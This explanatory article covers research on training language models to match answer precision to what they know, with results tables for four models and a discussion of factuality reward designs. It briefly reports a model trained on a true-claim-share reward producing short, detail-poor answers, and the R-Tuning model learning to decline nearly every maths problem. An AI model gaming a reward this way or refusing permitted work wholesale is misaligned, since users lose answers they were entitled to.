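The first stage is riskier for questions like Halloran's. If the model correctly answers "1931", it trains on "March 1931", a fact from the dataset that it may never have learned. This can push it towards giving detail it doesn't know, and Ellinger and Groh cite earlier evidence that teaching a model new facts at this stage can make it hallucinate more. If the model answers "2 May 1931", it trains on "I don't know", which can discourage it from giving the year it had right.

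### Training on what the model already knows

Ellinger and Groh avoid this by taking the level of precision from the model's own behaviour. Their main training questions ask when and where well-known people were born and died. For each one, they:

1. Sample 20 answers from the model.
2. Find the finest date or place that at least 16 of them support. A full date supports its month, year, decade and century, and a city supports its region, country and continent.
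3. Rewrite the sampled answers to state only that date or place, keeping the model's own wording where possible.
4. If at least 16 answers are usable but no date or place has enough support, use "I don't know" instead.
5. Fine-tune the model on the results, so that it learns to give such an answer on its first attempt.

For Halloran, the training answer would almost always be "1931", even if the samples gave a dozen different days. Training uses no answer key, so if the samples agree on something false, the model learns to repeat it. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's samples placed his birth in 1898, and after training it answered "1898".

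Agreement is harder to measure when the answer is something like an author or a company, which has no fixed levels of detail. For these answers, Ellinger and Groh used a recognition test on questions from GRANOLA-EQ, comparing each correct answer with 20 wrong ones of the same kind and level of detail. The model passed a level only if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than all 20 wrong ones, for three different wordings of the question. They then trained the model to give the most precise answer for which it had passed that level and every vaguer one.

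This test uses outside facts, but only those the model can pick out from the alternatives. It supplied only 69 to 85 training questions per model, while repeated answers supplied at least 3,000.

The resulting training sets differed greatly between models. In the set for the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, the training answer was an exact date for only 89 questions and "I don't know" for 748. In the set for the largest, Gemma 4 31B, those counts were 1,318 and 105.

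### Results for four models

Ellinger and Groh tested the models on people who weren't in the training data. They scored the models on their 100-point information scale, with a penalty of 1 for errors. A model that always abstains scores 0 on this scale.

Ellinger and Groh compared fine-tuning with three alternatives. The first was a prompt asking the model to give a broader answer when it was unsure of the details. The second was DRAG, which combines several answers into one. The third cut any answer more specific than a set level, such as the year, back to that level. They chose the level with the best test score, which gives this method an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

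Scores for dates:

| Model | Original | Prompt | DRAG | Best single level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Scores for places:

| Model | Original | Prompt | DRAG | Best single level | Fine-tuned |
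|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning raised all four models' scores for dates. The three smaller models also beat the best single level of precision for both dates and places, which suggests that they had learned when to be vague, not just to be vaguer overall. The difference was statistically clear in three of the six comparisons (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). LFM's lead on dates was negligible.

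On places, DRAG was clearly better than fine-tuning for Ministral, but its lead for Qwen was too small to be conclusive. DRAG needs 20 answers and another step to combine them for each question, while the fine-tuned model writes one answer. The prompt did little for the smaller models on dates and made Ministral worse on places, but it gave Gemma the best score on places of any method.

Ellinger and Groh ran a control experiment with LFM to test whether the gain came from the choice of training answers. They trained one copy on its own single answers, reworded but just as precise, and another on answers at the level of precision that its repeated answers supported. The first scored −75.6 on dates, slightly worse than with no training, and the second scored 3.5. Retraining a model on its own answers therefore doesn't alone explain the improvement.

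Individual answers show the intended behaviour. Before training, Gemma dated the film director David Lean's death to 20 April 1991, but he died on 16 April. After training, it answered "April 1991", which was correct. Ministral gave the correct exact date of Judy Garland's birth both before and after training.

### Why Gemma did worse

The largest model gained the least. On dates, Gemma's answers after fine-tuning scored significantly lower than its original answers shortened to the year. The fine-tuned Gemma also did worse than the original in a separate test on kinds of questions left out of training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. That test used Ellinger and Groh's ranking of pairs of answers, which places an abstention above a wrong answer.

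Gemma's original answer won 47% of the comparisons (1,103 of 2,368), and its fine-tuned answer won 14%. In 916 of those 1,103, the original model had abstained and the fine-tuned model gave a wrong answer. After fine-tuning, Gemma answered 36.2% of questions correctly, up from 25.4%, but the training had also made it much more likely to guess.

Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 16 of 20 answers to agree may have encouraged Gemma to answer despite disagreement, but they didn't retrain it with a stricter rule. The mix of training answers may also have contributed. Only about 2% of Gemma's training answers were "I don't know", compared with 22% of LFM's, because Gemma's samples about famous people nearly always agreed on at least a century or a continent. A model that usually abstains when it should may need more examples of abstention to keep doing so.

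The three smaller models' new answers won more comparisons than their original ones. Part of the difference may be that those models were less cautious to begin with, since their original accuracy on these questions was only 7% to 20%.

### Rewarding both detail and truth in long answers

A model answering a broad question can avoid errors by leaving facts out as well as by making them less precise. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward based only on the share of true claims led to short answers with little detail. Also rewarding the number of true claims could make answers stray from the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

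Their final reward has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that a fact-checking program finds to be true. B is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant facts. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and overall quality. Because of the logarithm, each extra fact adds less. Going from 10 true claims to 20 adds 0.65λ, but going from 50 to 60 adds only 0.18λ.

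Across six tests, the trained model's share of false claims was on average 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more true claims. The judging model rated its answers above the original's more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues' reward measures detail by the number of facts, not their precision. "Born in 1931" and "born on 14 March 1931" each count as one claim, and the first is six times as likely to be true. A model that knows the day gains nothing by giving it, except through the judge's overall preference. The reward could therefore produce answers full of true but imprecise facts.

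*Eat Your Precision* (2026) scores answers against a list of what a good answer should contain. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the share of the list that the answer covers and the share of the answer's statements that are true. With equal weights, an answer scores 0.67 if it covers the whole list but only half its statements are true, or if all its statements are true but it covers only half the list. The list could include the year of Halloran's birth in one case and the exact date in another, so this type of reward could account for how much precision a user needs.

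### The precision of the answer and the precision of the question

Ellinger and Groh's training teaches a model to adjust its answer to what it knows, but not to how precise an answer the user requested. All seven of their wordings for birth dates are versions of "When was this person born?", which a year or a decade can answer, and none specifies the day.

On SimpleQA, whose questions specify a level of precision, Ellinger and Groh's models also gave vaguer answers when unsure. The researchers didn't test whether people would accept those answers. They compared preferences only on GRANOLA-EQ, because whether a coarse answer is acceptable depends on the question.

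The same procedure wouldn't be enough for more precise questions. If the question were "On what day in 1931 was Halloran born?", the samples would agree only on 1931, and the model would learn to repeat the year given in the question. The training answer should instead be "I don't know the day". For "On what day was she born?", it should be "In 1931, but I don't know the day", and for "In what decade was she born?", it should be "the 1930s". Twenty sampled dates would show what the model knows in each case, but the answer would also have to depend on the wording of the question.

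No published method appears to train a model on requests for the same fact at several levels of precision. In the closest work, Arora and colleagues' models adjust to a stated level of caution, and a model that Jiang and colleagues trained to rewrite claims adjusts to a requested level of confidence.

Such training would also need plenty of dates that the model knows to the day. Without them, the model might learn to answer every request for a day with "I don't know the day", much as the R-Tuning model learned to decline nearly every maths problem.
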